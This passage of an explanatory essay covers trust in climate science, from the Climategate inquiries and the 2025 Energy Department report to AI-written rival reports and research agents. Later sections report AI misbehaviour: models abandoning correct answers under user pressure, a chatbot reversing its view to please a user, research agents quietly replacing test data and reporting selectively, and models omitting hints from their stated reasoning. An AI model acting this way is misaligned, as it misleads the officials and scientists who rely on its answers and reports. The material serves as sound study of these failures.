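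Other critics accepted more of it. In *Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature*, written for a sceptic group, Whitehouse welcomed the open code and the analysis but rejected Muller's claim about the cause of the warming, and thought the data before 1850 too sparse. Judith Curry, a climate scientist and co-author of the study of cities, said that nobody she listened to doubted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. For her the question was whether human activity or natural variation had the larger effect. Critics like these were now arguing about what had caused the warming rather than whether the thermometers were right.

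Mann found it ironic that a Koch-funded project had confirmed what climate scientists had known for nearly two decades. The project added little for specialists, but it was more valuable to people who distrusted them, because Muller had shared that distrust and had looked for the errors such people suspected.

The British journalist George Monbiot, who supports action on climate change, also changed his mind. Soon after the emails appeared, he called for Jones to resign. After the Russell report, he concluded in *Filth and Fury* (Monbiot, 2010) that Jones should stay, "but only just", and still faulted him for secrecy.

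### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

While the email inquiries were starting, the IPCC had to admit a real error. Its 2007 report on the effects of climate change said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Glaciologists knew this was impossible unless melting sped up enormously.

The date in the IPCC report came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. WWF had relied on a 1999 magazine article in which an Indian glaciologist discussed an unpublished study. The study did not give that date. The next sentence in the IPCC report said that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. Those figures seem to have come from a 1996 estimate for all glaciers outside the polar regions, for the year 2350.

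The paragraph even contradicted itself, since glaciers that had vanished could not still cover 100,000 square kilometres. It still passed review. Japan's government had asked how certain the statement was, but the authors kept the date. IPCC rules allowed sources that had not been peer reviewed if the authors checked their quality, but in this case nobody checked thoroughly. The claim appeared on one page out of 938 and was not in the summary for policymakers. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged the mistake and expressed regret.

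The WWF report contained the date, so checking the citation would not have caught this error. A reviewer had to trace the claim through each source to the original study. A language model's synthesis can go wrong in the same way.

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council judged the assessment process successful overall but called for stricter enforcement of the rules. It wanted review editors to make sure that authors dealt properly with reviewers' comments, and it asked for clearer guidance on unpublished sources. It also recommended a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee to act between meetings of governments. The IPCC adopted many of these proposals, along with a formal procedure for correcting errors. Such a procedure gives readers a better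 reason to trust a long report than a claim that it contains no mistakes.

### What happened to public trust

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) reports surveys of 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and another 1,001 around New Year 2010, about six weeks after the emails appeared. It also includes figures from May 2011.

| Share of Americans who | 2008 | January 2010 | May 2011 |
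|---|---|---|---|
| think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| think humans are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| are somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| trust scientists on global warming | 83% | 74% | 76% |

The emails can explain only part of the fall. Only 29% of Americans had heard of them, and about a quarter had followed the story at all. Of those who had followed it, 53% (about 13% of all adults) said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% reported no change and 5% said their trust had risen.

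Leiserowitz and colleagues point to other causes as well. Unemployment had risen from 6.6% to 10%, news coverage of climate change had shrunk, and Gallup had found belief in global warming falling months before the emails came out. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds. Some who said the emails had lowered their trust may have had little to begin with.

Among those who followed the story, 80% of conservatives and 9% of liberals said they now trusted scientists less. These figures come from fewer than 300 people, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error. Strongly individualistic people were the most likely to say they had lost trust.

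Internet searches suggest that the wider public soon lost interest in the scandal. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) describes a study in which searches surged after the scandal but quickly fell. The researchers saw no sign of a lasting rise in scepticism.

Much of the trust that people lost had been warranted. Among those following the story in January 2010, 69% agreed that scientists had changed their results to make warming look worse. The rebuilt curves showed that this was false for the temperature record. People who concluded only that CRU had been secretive were right. The survey took place before any inquiry reported, so it can't show how many people the inquiries reassured. The small recovery in trust by 2011 is within the margin of error. All these figures are too old to show how much Americans trust climate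 scientists today.

### Openness and harassment

Opening the records gave people better grounds for trust, even where it changed few minds. Before 2009, an outsider who doubted CRU's curve had to weigh its scientists' word against their critics'. After the Russell inquiry and Berkeley Earth, that outsider could run the analysis or ask any competent programmer to. This is useful to a minister, who needs to know whether hostile experts have tried and failed to refute a result. It was never likely to persuade people whose objections did not depend on the data.

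Requests for records can also do harm. In 2007 and 2008 CRU received six formal requests. Over five days in July 2009 it received about 60, most of them asking for confidentiality agreements with foreign weather services. One still contained a template's instruction to insert the names of "5 or so countries". CRU was too small to answer so many requests and carry on with its research.

Mann, Gavin Schmidt and seven other climate scientists told the Russell inquiry that they faced hate mail, threats, and demands for "every draft, every intermediate calculation, and every email". Hot Topic's *Wake the world* quotes their submission. Jones received death threats and said he had considered suicide.

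Russell and colleagues thought the campaign was organised, but that CRU had helped to provoke it by refusing reasonable requests earlier. If CRU had published its station list with each version of the record, it could have answered many of the requests with a link.

They recommended that scientists publish, at the same time as a paper, all the data and code that others need to repeat the result. For other material, they pointed to an American rule on federally funded research that exempts drafts, peer reviews and messages between colleagues from disclosure. This exemption is sensible for research by people, because a critic can test the temperature curve without knowing what Jones said about it in private. For a research agent, disclosure would have to include the intermediate steps, because they may be the only record of how it reached its conclusion.

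## Rival assessments: the US Energy Department's 2025 report and AI under pressure

CRU's critics mostly looked for errors in other people's work. In 2025 the US government went further and commissioned its own review of climate science from five researchers who had long disputed mainstream conclusions. The Department of Energy published it on 29 July as *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*.

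On the same day, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced a plan to rescind its endangerment finding. The EPA had concluded in 2009 that carbon dioxide and five other greenhouse gases or groups of gases endanger public health and welfare. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program calls the finding the basis of greenhouse-gas regulation in the United States. The EPA cited the new report at least 16 times in its proposal.

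### The five authors and their case

Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose the report's authors himself. John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, developed the first satellite record of global temperature. Judith Curry is a former head of earth and atmospheric sciences at Georgia Tech and worked with Muller's team at Berkeley. Steven Koonin, a physicist, was chief scientist at BP and then an under secretary in Obama's Energy Department. Ross McKitrick is a Canadian economist.

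The five accept that human emissions are raising carbon dioxide levels and that some of the added gas stays in the air for centuries, but they dispute how much harm it does. According to the Department of Energy's summary of their findings, warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They also conclude that US records do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense, and that US policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate, and only after a long delay.

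On the day of publication, Spencer (2025) wrote in *The DOE Scientific Report Underpinning the EPA's Decision* that the authors had asked for complete autonomy and that nobody had pressed them towards any conclusion.

Curry defended the report as a remedy for one-sided assessments. The science reporter Clare Zhang (2025), in *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, quotes Curry's argument that disagreement among experts is "essential information for policy makers" and that earlier assessments had hidden it. Curry also answered the American Meteorological Society's criticism of the report by citing the society's own standards, which call for authors who hold the full range of defensible views.

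Curry is right that a minister should hear about real disagreement. The 13 scientists who revised Gemini's draft on the Atlantic circulation removed a false consensus for the same reason. But a minister also needs to know how much evidence supports each side. Paul Higgins of the American Meteorological Society contrasts assessment with legal advocacy, in which each side makes its strongest case and leaves the counter-case to someone else. The Energy Department report's five authors all came from one side of the argument, so it could show that a disagreement existed but not reliably how large it was.

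### The review by 85 scientists

The Energy Department gave the public 30 days to comment on the report. In that time, more than 85 scientists wrote a 459-page reply, which Dessler and Kopp (2025) summarise in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. The scientists say the report misrepresents research, selects convenient data, and uses faulty statistics or none.

Many of Dessler and Kopp's examples concern omissions. The report says that the number of hurricanes reaching the US coast shows no trend. Dessler and Kopp agree, but add that nobody expected one. They say the report ignores evidence that hurricanes are growing stronger, intensifying faster and bringing more rain. The report also features the US Corn Belt to argue that climate models project too much warming. That region covers less than 1% of the planet, and changes in land use and natural climate variations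 have largely offset greenhouse warming there.

Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* includes a similar complaint from Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist whose work the Energy Department report cites. The report correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide, but left out her results on nutrition. When carbon dioxide doubled, the protein in wheat and rice fell by about 10% and the B vitamins by about 30%.

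As with Gemini's draft on the Atlantic circulation, checking the citations would not have revealed the omission.

Dessler and Kopp also found that nearly 11% of the report's citations are to its five authors' own work, and that in two chapters the share is more than a quarter. The average in the IPCC's 2021 report was 2.4%. Spencer gives a lower figure for the Energy Department report, 6.6% of about 350 references, perhaps because he counted each study once. Self-citation suggests a narrow selection of evidence, though it is not an error in itself.

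The 85 scientists were volunteers who had organised themselves to criticise the report, so they were not neutral judges either. Dessler and Kopp acknowledge that the reply must contain mistakes because it was written so quickly. Some of the report's criticisms of models have support elsewhere. Simpson and colleagues, for example, agree that most simulations show too much warming in the tropical troposphere.

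The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a separate study in September 2025. Its committee used peer-reviewed research and more than 200 public comments, and more than a dozen reviewers checked the result. The study concluded that the evidence behind the 2009 finding had grown stronger. The Academies paid for it from their own endowments to keep it independent. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, still called the decision to do it "a blatant partisan act".

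Curry praised the 85 scientists' effort but saw no reason to change any of the report's conclusions. Wright disbanded the group on 3 September, the day after comments closed. Curry said its members would continue independently, answer serious comments and issue a revised report. No rule required them to answer comments, whereas IPCC authors must answer every comment on their formal drafts.

### Eighteen secret meetings

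Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the Energy Department over how it had set up the working group. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to meet in public, open their records and have a balanced membership. Lesley Clark (2025) reports in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* that in December the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken transparency law, and that the judge ordered it to hand over the records.

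On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the department had violated the law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), the records indicated the group had met in secret at least 18 times. Young did not bar the department from using the report or keeping it online. He dismissed the EPA from the case after finding "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law, according to the docket summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

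The ruling concerned how the group worked, and the report's claims could be true even if the group met in secret. But the records disclosed through the lawsuit weaken two reasons for trusting the report.

The first is peer review. The Department of Energy (2025) said in its press release that its own research community had reviewed the report. Travis Fisher, the adviser who organised the work, sent the text to eight reviewers on Saturday 19 July and asked them to finish by the end of Monday (*Review of CWG Report*, Fisher, 2025). One reviewer replied that the many topics "would take more time to properly review", according to court records described in *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show* (Waldman, 2026). The department published the report eight days after the deadline.

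Some of those reviewers were harsh. *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026) quotes one who called the criticism of climate models "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". Fisher told the authors he expected most of the comments to be rejected. McKitrick says the authors went through all the comments carefully and revised the draft.

The emails are also relevant to the report's purpose. In April 2025, Spencer wrote to colleagues that he hoped their work would supply "reasonable scientific doubt" about the science behind the 2009 finding. Fisher told the group that coordination with the EPA's legal team would increase. The EPA later told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group, which seems inconsistent with Fisher's message. Spencer maintains that the group had no restrictions and was not told how the government would use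 the report. He adds that governments use IPCC reports in the same way.

That comparison is partly fair, because a report can be sound even if a government wants it to support a policy. But the IPCC's authors have to satisfy reviewers and governments with opposing interests, whereas the Energy Department report's five authors had only eight reviewers and three days, and the department wanted the result.

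### A repeal that did not rely on the report

The EPA announced the final repeal on 12 February 2026 and published it six days later as *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026). The agency says in a footnote that, "in light of concerns raised by some commenters", it "is not relying" on the Energy Department report for any part of the decision.

The EPA argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases fall within the Act. It added that standards for US vehicles would make no material difference to the harms it had identified in 2009. It also said that it could not settle the remaining scientific controversies under its reading of the law.

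Dessler thinks the EPA dropped the report because it could not defend it in court. The footnote gives that view some support, but the agency also had a legal motive. The Harvard programme points out that if the courts accept the argument about the EPA's powers, later administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act. A repeal based on doubtful science would have been easier to reverse.

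The critics got the report removed from the rule but failed to stop the rule itself. The courts may never have to decide whether the report was right about the climate.

The repeal took effect on 20 April, according to *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (Chemnick, 2026). Health and environmental groups, 24 states, a dozen cities and counties, and 18 young people, among others, have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (Jones Day, 2026) also describes a petition by 16 groups asking the EPA to reconsider. Those groups, and the states in a separate petition, object that the final rule relied on technical analyses done after public comment closed. In June, environmental and health groups filed another case over the agency's procedures, as *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal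 process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports. On 29 July most of the challengers asked the appeals court to pause the main case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo part of its analysis.

The objection about late analyses matters for trust as well as for law. The Energy Department report had serious faults, but the public could read it and scientists could respond to it before the EPA decided. Nobody outside the government could do that with the later analyses.

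### Cheaper to write than to answer

Five authors wrote the Energy Department's 141-page report in less than five months. More than 85 scientists then took a month to write a reply more than three times as long. Another 114 public health researchers sent the EPA a rebuttal, and the National Academies sped up a study to meet the EPA's deadline. These figures suggest that the responses took far more work than the report, although they don't measure hours.

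For example, the report says that US tide gauges show no obvious acceleration in sea-level rise, a claim that takes one sentence and no statistics to make. To answer it, Dessler and Kopp had to point to the global record, in which the rate of rise more than doubled between 1992 and 2024, from about 2 to 4.6 millimetres a year, and cite statistical tests on many US gauges, both individually and together.

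The dispute over RCP8.5, a high-emissions path, is similar. On this path, the drivers of warming reach 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Many climate impact studies have used it, and some treated it as what would happen without new policies. In May 2025, President Trump criticised federal agencies for relying on it in his order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The Energy Department report claims more broadly that widely used scenarios have overstated emissions.

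Dessler and Kopp reply that scientists deliberately choose emissions paths that span a wide range, and that emissions are now near the middle of the range in the IPCC's 2021 report. That report's middle path would very likely bring 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by late this century. The argument revived in 2026, after scientists planning the next round of model experiments set their highest path below RCP8.5, which critics treated as an admission of error.

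The critics have a point about studies that presented RCP8.5 as the expected future. But, as with Hansen's Scenario A, a model isn't wrong just because the world doesn't follow the scenario it was given. Still, the accusation that "they used an impossible scenario" takes much less time to make than to answer.

A critique that takes a lot of work to answer may still be right. Muller's questions about weather stations also took years to answer, and the answers were worth having. But when critiques take less work to write than to answer, a government can raise doubts faster than scientists can examine them, particularly when the official assessments are slow. The IPCC's current round of reports will not end until 2029 or 2030. Governments have repeatedly failed to agree on when the main reports should appear, including at a meeting in Lima in October 2025. Some want them ready for the United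 Nations' 2028 review of climate action, while others say this would leave poorer countries too little time to take part.

### When AI writes the rival report

Language models make the first step even easier. In March 2025 a small journal, *Science of Climate Change*, published *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*. The paper listed Grok 3, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author. The human co-authors, who included the long-standing climate sceptics Willie Soon and David Legates, said they had guided the model's work.

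One of the paper's arguments is that human emissions are only about 4% of the carbon dioxide that enters the air each year, so they can't be causing the increase. Oceans, plants and soils do release far more, but they also absorb it again. The relevant sum is

change in the air = human emissions + natural release − natural uptake

Humans emit roughly 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and the amount in the air grows by roughly 5 billion. Nature must therefore absorb about 6 billion tonnes more than it releases, so the level would be falling without human emissions.

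The paper also claims that hardly any of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for long, whereas the Energy Department's five authors accept that some of it persists for centuries. A reader who counted the two documents as separate evidence against the mainstream view would miss this contradiction on basic chemistry.

People chose the paper's question, guided its drafts and decided to publish it, though naming a machine as lead author may make it look impartial. Without a record of their instructions, nobody can tell how much the conclusion came from the evidence rather than from them.

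AI may also contribute to the National Climate Assessment, a report Congress requires on how warming affects the US. The Trump administration dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next edition. Ryan Maue, a former chief scientist of the US weather and ocean agency, then said he was writing a new version as a volunteer with help from Grok and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to E&E News' *It's the gold standard of US climate research*. In mid-2026 the administration put a climate sceptic, Matthew Wielicki, in charge of the assessment, as Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment* reports. Neither article establishes how much AI-written text the final version will contain.

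In one of the scenarios Holly Jean Buck and colleagues imagine, people come to regard AI summaries as more complete and less biased than human ones. Political groups then use AI to produce "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same papers. Some appear while the official report is still under review, and their sponsors complain that the IPCC ignored a superior analysis. Governments bring their own AI systems to the meetings that approve the IPCC's summary, and readers "shop for" the version they like.

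One suggestion is that each IPCC chapter team could produce its own AI version of the chapter and explain publicly where its judgement differs. This could show readers what the experts add, but Holly Jean Buck and colleagues expect it to be tiring and demoralising for authors. Each team would also be answering only one AI version, while other groups could generate as many as they liked.

The same scenario has an advantage, because anyone could use AI to search the literature for studies that the official report had left out. A shadow report that included such a study would be useful, whoever paid for it.

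### A model that changed its view

Someone who wants a favourable assessment from a language model may only need to argue with it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote *The Anthropic Framing of a Climate Realism LLM Design* in December 2025 about its conversation with a user. The text appeared on Curry's website, Climate Etc., but the user was another writer.

Claude first described the Energy Department report as a particular viewpoint within climate science and used IPCC assessments as the baseline. The user objected: "Your assumptions are limited to ideological science, not science." He then referred Claude to his own article, which argues that climate change is a "wicked" problem, too complex and uncertain for ordinary analysis. Claude called its first answer "wrong" and described the report as "climate pragmatism".

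The text describes no new measurement and no error in the IPCC's evidence. It offers some sensible advice, such as keeping observations apart from projections and giving the IPCC's confidence ratings when discussing extreme outcomes, but follows it badly. It uses ratings from the IPCC's 2013 report as evidence that catastrophic changes are improbable, although by 2021 the IPCC had only medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation would not collapse abruptly this century.

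The text also describes a 2023 experiment in which the same user asked Google's chatbot Bard to create an "algorithm" from the writings of Curry, Koonin and two other critics. Bard's answer about California's high-speed railway then changed from a list of benefits to a prediction that the railway would have a limited effect on the climate. The user took this as evidence that chatbots have a bias people can correct, but it equally suggests that a chatbot will argue from whatever position its user supplies.

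To separate these explanations, one user could tell the model that its assessment of the report was too harsh, and another, in a fresh conversation, could say it was too lenient. If the model agreed with both, neither answer would be evidence about the climate.

### Fifteen models under challenge

UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, and University College London systematically tested up to 33 models in 13 languages for this weakness. They presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya on 16 November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article, describes the results.

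To test sycophancy, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then by claiming to be experts, and finally with invented evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers. Under this pressure, some models endorsed false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. The news report doesn't give the share of answers that changed, so this figure shows how little pressure it took to change those answers, but not how often models changed their answers. For example, if a model gave 100 correct answers, about 8 would have changed at the first objection if it eventually changed 10, and about 72 if it changed 90.

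The tests also covered accuracy without any challenge.

| Task | Whose score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook-style climate questions | Best models | 88–96% |
| Whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | Strongest models | 71–77% |
| Whether two policies together achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects | Average of models | 33.8% |

The last task had three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. The second task is closest to writing an assessment, but it covers only one piece of evidence at a time, while writing an IPCC chapter requires weighing hundreds.

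The models' scores also varied by language. They averaged 88.6% in English, with similar results in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A person asking in Swahili would get nearly twice as many wrong answers as one asking in English. Many speakers of the four lower-scoring languages live in places highly vulnerable to climate change.

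These results raise doubts about whether AI will give officials who don't work in English more equal access to climate science. If a model changes its answer under pressure, an official without the expertise of the scientists in the Gemini study might also mistake the change for a correction.

A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because users are sometimes right. The UNESCO challenges targeted correct answers, so they can't distinguish a model that weighs evidence well from one that would keep any answer. A fuller test would also challenge wrong answers with genuine evidence and measure how often the model corrected itself.

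### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same ability to argue patiently can also move users' beliefs towards the evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the model's claims and rated nearly all of them true.

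In that experiment, the researchers instructed the model to argue against the false belief. Someone seeking support for a belief would give the opposite instruction or keep objecting. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can correct people, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

*Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) studied American adults who used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found the claims and the answers depended mainly on their own views and backgrounds. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, were familiar with ChatGPT or were younger gave higher ratings. If people's prior opinions largely determine whom they believe, a better chatbot may gain little trust from those who most need correcting. The ratings measure acceptance, so they cannot show whether the answers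 deserved to be believed.

AI can also help check claims in bulk. Markus Leippold and colleagues built Climinator, a system that compares a claim with sources such as IPCC reports. Several language models, each drawing on different documents, debate the claim, and another model produces the verdict. When the team added a debater that drew on climate-denial material, the system still reached the mainstream conclusion. This result is encouraging evidence against sycophancy, but the claims came from websites that had already fact-checked them, so they were probably easier to check than new arguments.

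Such systems could reduce the work of answering a rival report. A program can find every citation in 141 pages and retrieve the papers in minutes, but judging them is harder. The strongest models were roughly 75% accurate in the UNESCO tests. At that rate, a system that made one judgement about each of the Energy Department report's 350 references would get about 88 wrong. Scientists would still have to find those errors, and the system would also need to search for studies that the report never cited.

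### Pressure from governments

Governments, like users, can push a model towards an answer. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. On the same day, the administration's AI plan directed the US standards agency to remove references to climate change and misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risks.

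Neither document tells a company what its model must say about global warming, and asking for honesty about uncertainty is reasonable. The difficulty is who decides what is uncertain. After the court ruling, an Energy Department spokesman said that climate science was "far from settled". An official who agreed could fault a model for accurately stating that humans have warmed the planet, and a company seeking federal contracts would have a reason to soften the answer.

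A change of this kind would be harder to trace than the pressure on the five authors, whose emails came out in court. A developer can alter a model's answers through training or hidden instructions without publishing a new report for scientists to criticise. Asking every new version the same questions would show that the answers had changed, but not who wanted the change.

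## AI research agents and the difficulty of auditing them

Anyone can check a chatbot's answer about the climate against an IPCC report. Research agents are harder to audit because they produce conclusions that no earlier report contains and may take hundreds of steps to reach them.

### From a question to a report

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, is one of the better documented research agents. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe how it works:

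1. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding out why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks at once. Some search the literature, and others write and run code to analyse the data.
3. It adds a summary of each result to a shared record, which Edison calls a world model.
4. It uses that record to choose the next tasks, and repeats the cycle for up to 12 hours.
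5. When it rates the objective as complete, it writes three or four reports. Each statement cites either a paper or the notebook of code behind it.

An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Research groups that worked with Edison estimated that the findings of a long run would have taken them about six months to reach.

In the mouse study, human researchers had already analysed the data but not yet published their results. Kosmos reached the same main explanation, that the cooled brain saves energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of the 15 chemicals it ranked highest were also in the researchers' top 15.

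### How accurate Kosmos was

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to classify each as supported or refuted. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves. The counts below follow from the percentages Edison published.

| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share |
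|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretation combines results from the data and the literature into a conclusion, which is the part a minister would act on. With only 19 such statements, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77%. But Mitchener and colleagues also found from experience that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. In the mouse study, it concluded that the brain was not making new building blocks, although the data came from a single moment and could not show whether it was.

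Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and the report doesn't show which. The test also didn't measure whether Kosmos had chosen the right analyses to run.

### Research agents in 2026

Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works by writing code, discusses its approach with the scientist and continues from one project to the next. Several drug companies use it. The announcement gives no new accuracy figure, though Edison Scientific puts expert agreement with its data analyses above 75%. The company also publishes tests of many models in *Benchmarks*, which added results on study-sized biology problems in October 2026.

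*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built by Google researchers improved on the best published human result in 86 of 107 AI research problems. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent whose model predicted survival in a group of patients that the researchers had kept hidden from the agent. That is stronger evidence than a good fit to data the agent has seen.

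Laboratory experiments have confirmed several findings by AI systems. But Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that evidence for the full cycle, in which the AI revises its hypothesis based on experimental results, is still often anecdotal. Biology experiments are slow and expensive, so these agents get far fewer corrections than weather models do.

### Faults that the finished paper hides

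Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for faults that readers of the agents' papers might miss. They invented a puzzle so that the agents could not have seen it on the internet. Each agent had to design and test a program that would learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, then write a paper.

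They looked for four faults:

- **Unsuitable test data.** The agents could choose among 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever their order. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices were easy datasets, compared with 18% when it could not.
- **Leaked test data.** A program that has seen the test answers during training will score too well. Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20 or 30% of the answers, so an honest program could score only about 80 or 70%. They found no sign that either agent had trained on the test data. But four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported scores of 97% or more, because the agent had replaced the test data with a smaller or invented set. The papers sometimes didn't mention this.
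- **Misused measures.** The agents had two equally good ways to score a program. They didn't pick the more flattering one, but the order in which the instructions listed the measures affected their choice.
- **Selective reporting.** Each agent runs several experiments and picks one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst results in training now had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 picked that one in 49% of trials, but never before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory the share rose from 1 to 10%.

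Selective reporting matters beyond puzzles. If an agent looks for a nonexistent effect in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Kosmos runs an average of 166 data analyses, and a reader who sees only the one that worked can't tell how many failed.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to decide whether papers contained each fault. Half of the papers did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

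| Fault | Right from the paper alone | Right with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable test data | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless for finding these faults. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, but the model still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound papers. If 100 of every 1,000 papers had a given fault, the model would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

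Luo and colleagues created some of the faults by inserting leaks into the code by hand and altering the logs to match. Leaks that an agent introduces itself might be harder to spot. The two agents are more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

### A new analysis every time

Climate models also contain a great deal of code, but researchers at many centres have run, compared and repaired them for decades. Correcting a model's cloud formula helps everyone who later uses the model, whereas correcting an agent's analysis improves only that analysis, because the agent will write different code for the next question.

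In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, the physicist Larry Engelhardt (2026) similarly contrasts AI-generated simulations with standard scientific software. Few people read the code of standard software, but its users can trust it because millions of others would probably have noticed a systematic error. An AI-generated simulation lacks this check because it is "an artifact with a population of one". Its mistakes are also hard to see, because a wrong simulation can run smoothly and produce a convincing graph.

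An agent lasts longer than any of its analyses, so it could build up a track record, but developers keep changing their agents. Edison announced a rebuilt Kosmos six months after the original, and the original's 79.4% may not apply to the new version. Luo and colleagues had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the language models in The AI Scientist v2, during their study because it was no longer supported. Researchers can still test a withdrawn system's stored forecasts, as they did with old climate projections, but the results won't show how a newer system will perform.

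Even an unchanged agent can give different answers. Mitchener and colleagues say that separate runs of Kosmos may not reach the same discoveries, and that its direction depends on how the scientist words the objective. In early tests, preparing the same data differently also led to different results.

Agents can, however, repeat a study overnight, which few human teams would do. Edison checked two of Kosmos's discoveries this way by giving its data-analysis agent the original data and the claim. All five runs supported the claim in both cases. Agreement between runs of one model is weak evidence, as Engelhardt also notes, so Edison's further tests on other groups' data were more informative.

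An agent's explanation of its choices, whether given to an auditor or recorded in a log, may leave out what actually determined the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

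People also give unreliable accounts of their own thinking, but Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that human scientists have a reason to be careful because they can lose their reputations or careers for misleading others, while agents face no such penalty. Mo proposes judging the evidence for a claim rather than how it was reached. An auditor can rerun the code that produced a number without knowing why the agent wrote that code. This works less well for choices such as which studies to leave out, because the auditor also needs to judge the reason for the choice.

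### What an outsider needs to repeat an analysis

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 research systems had released. Most of the systems do AI research, so the paper's counts may not apply to medicine or climate science. The table combines those counts with what Edison provided for the seven discoveries in the Kosmos paper.

| What an outsider needs | Why | What developers provide |
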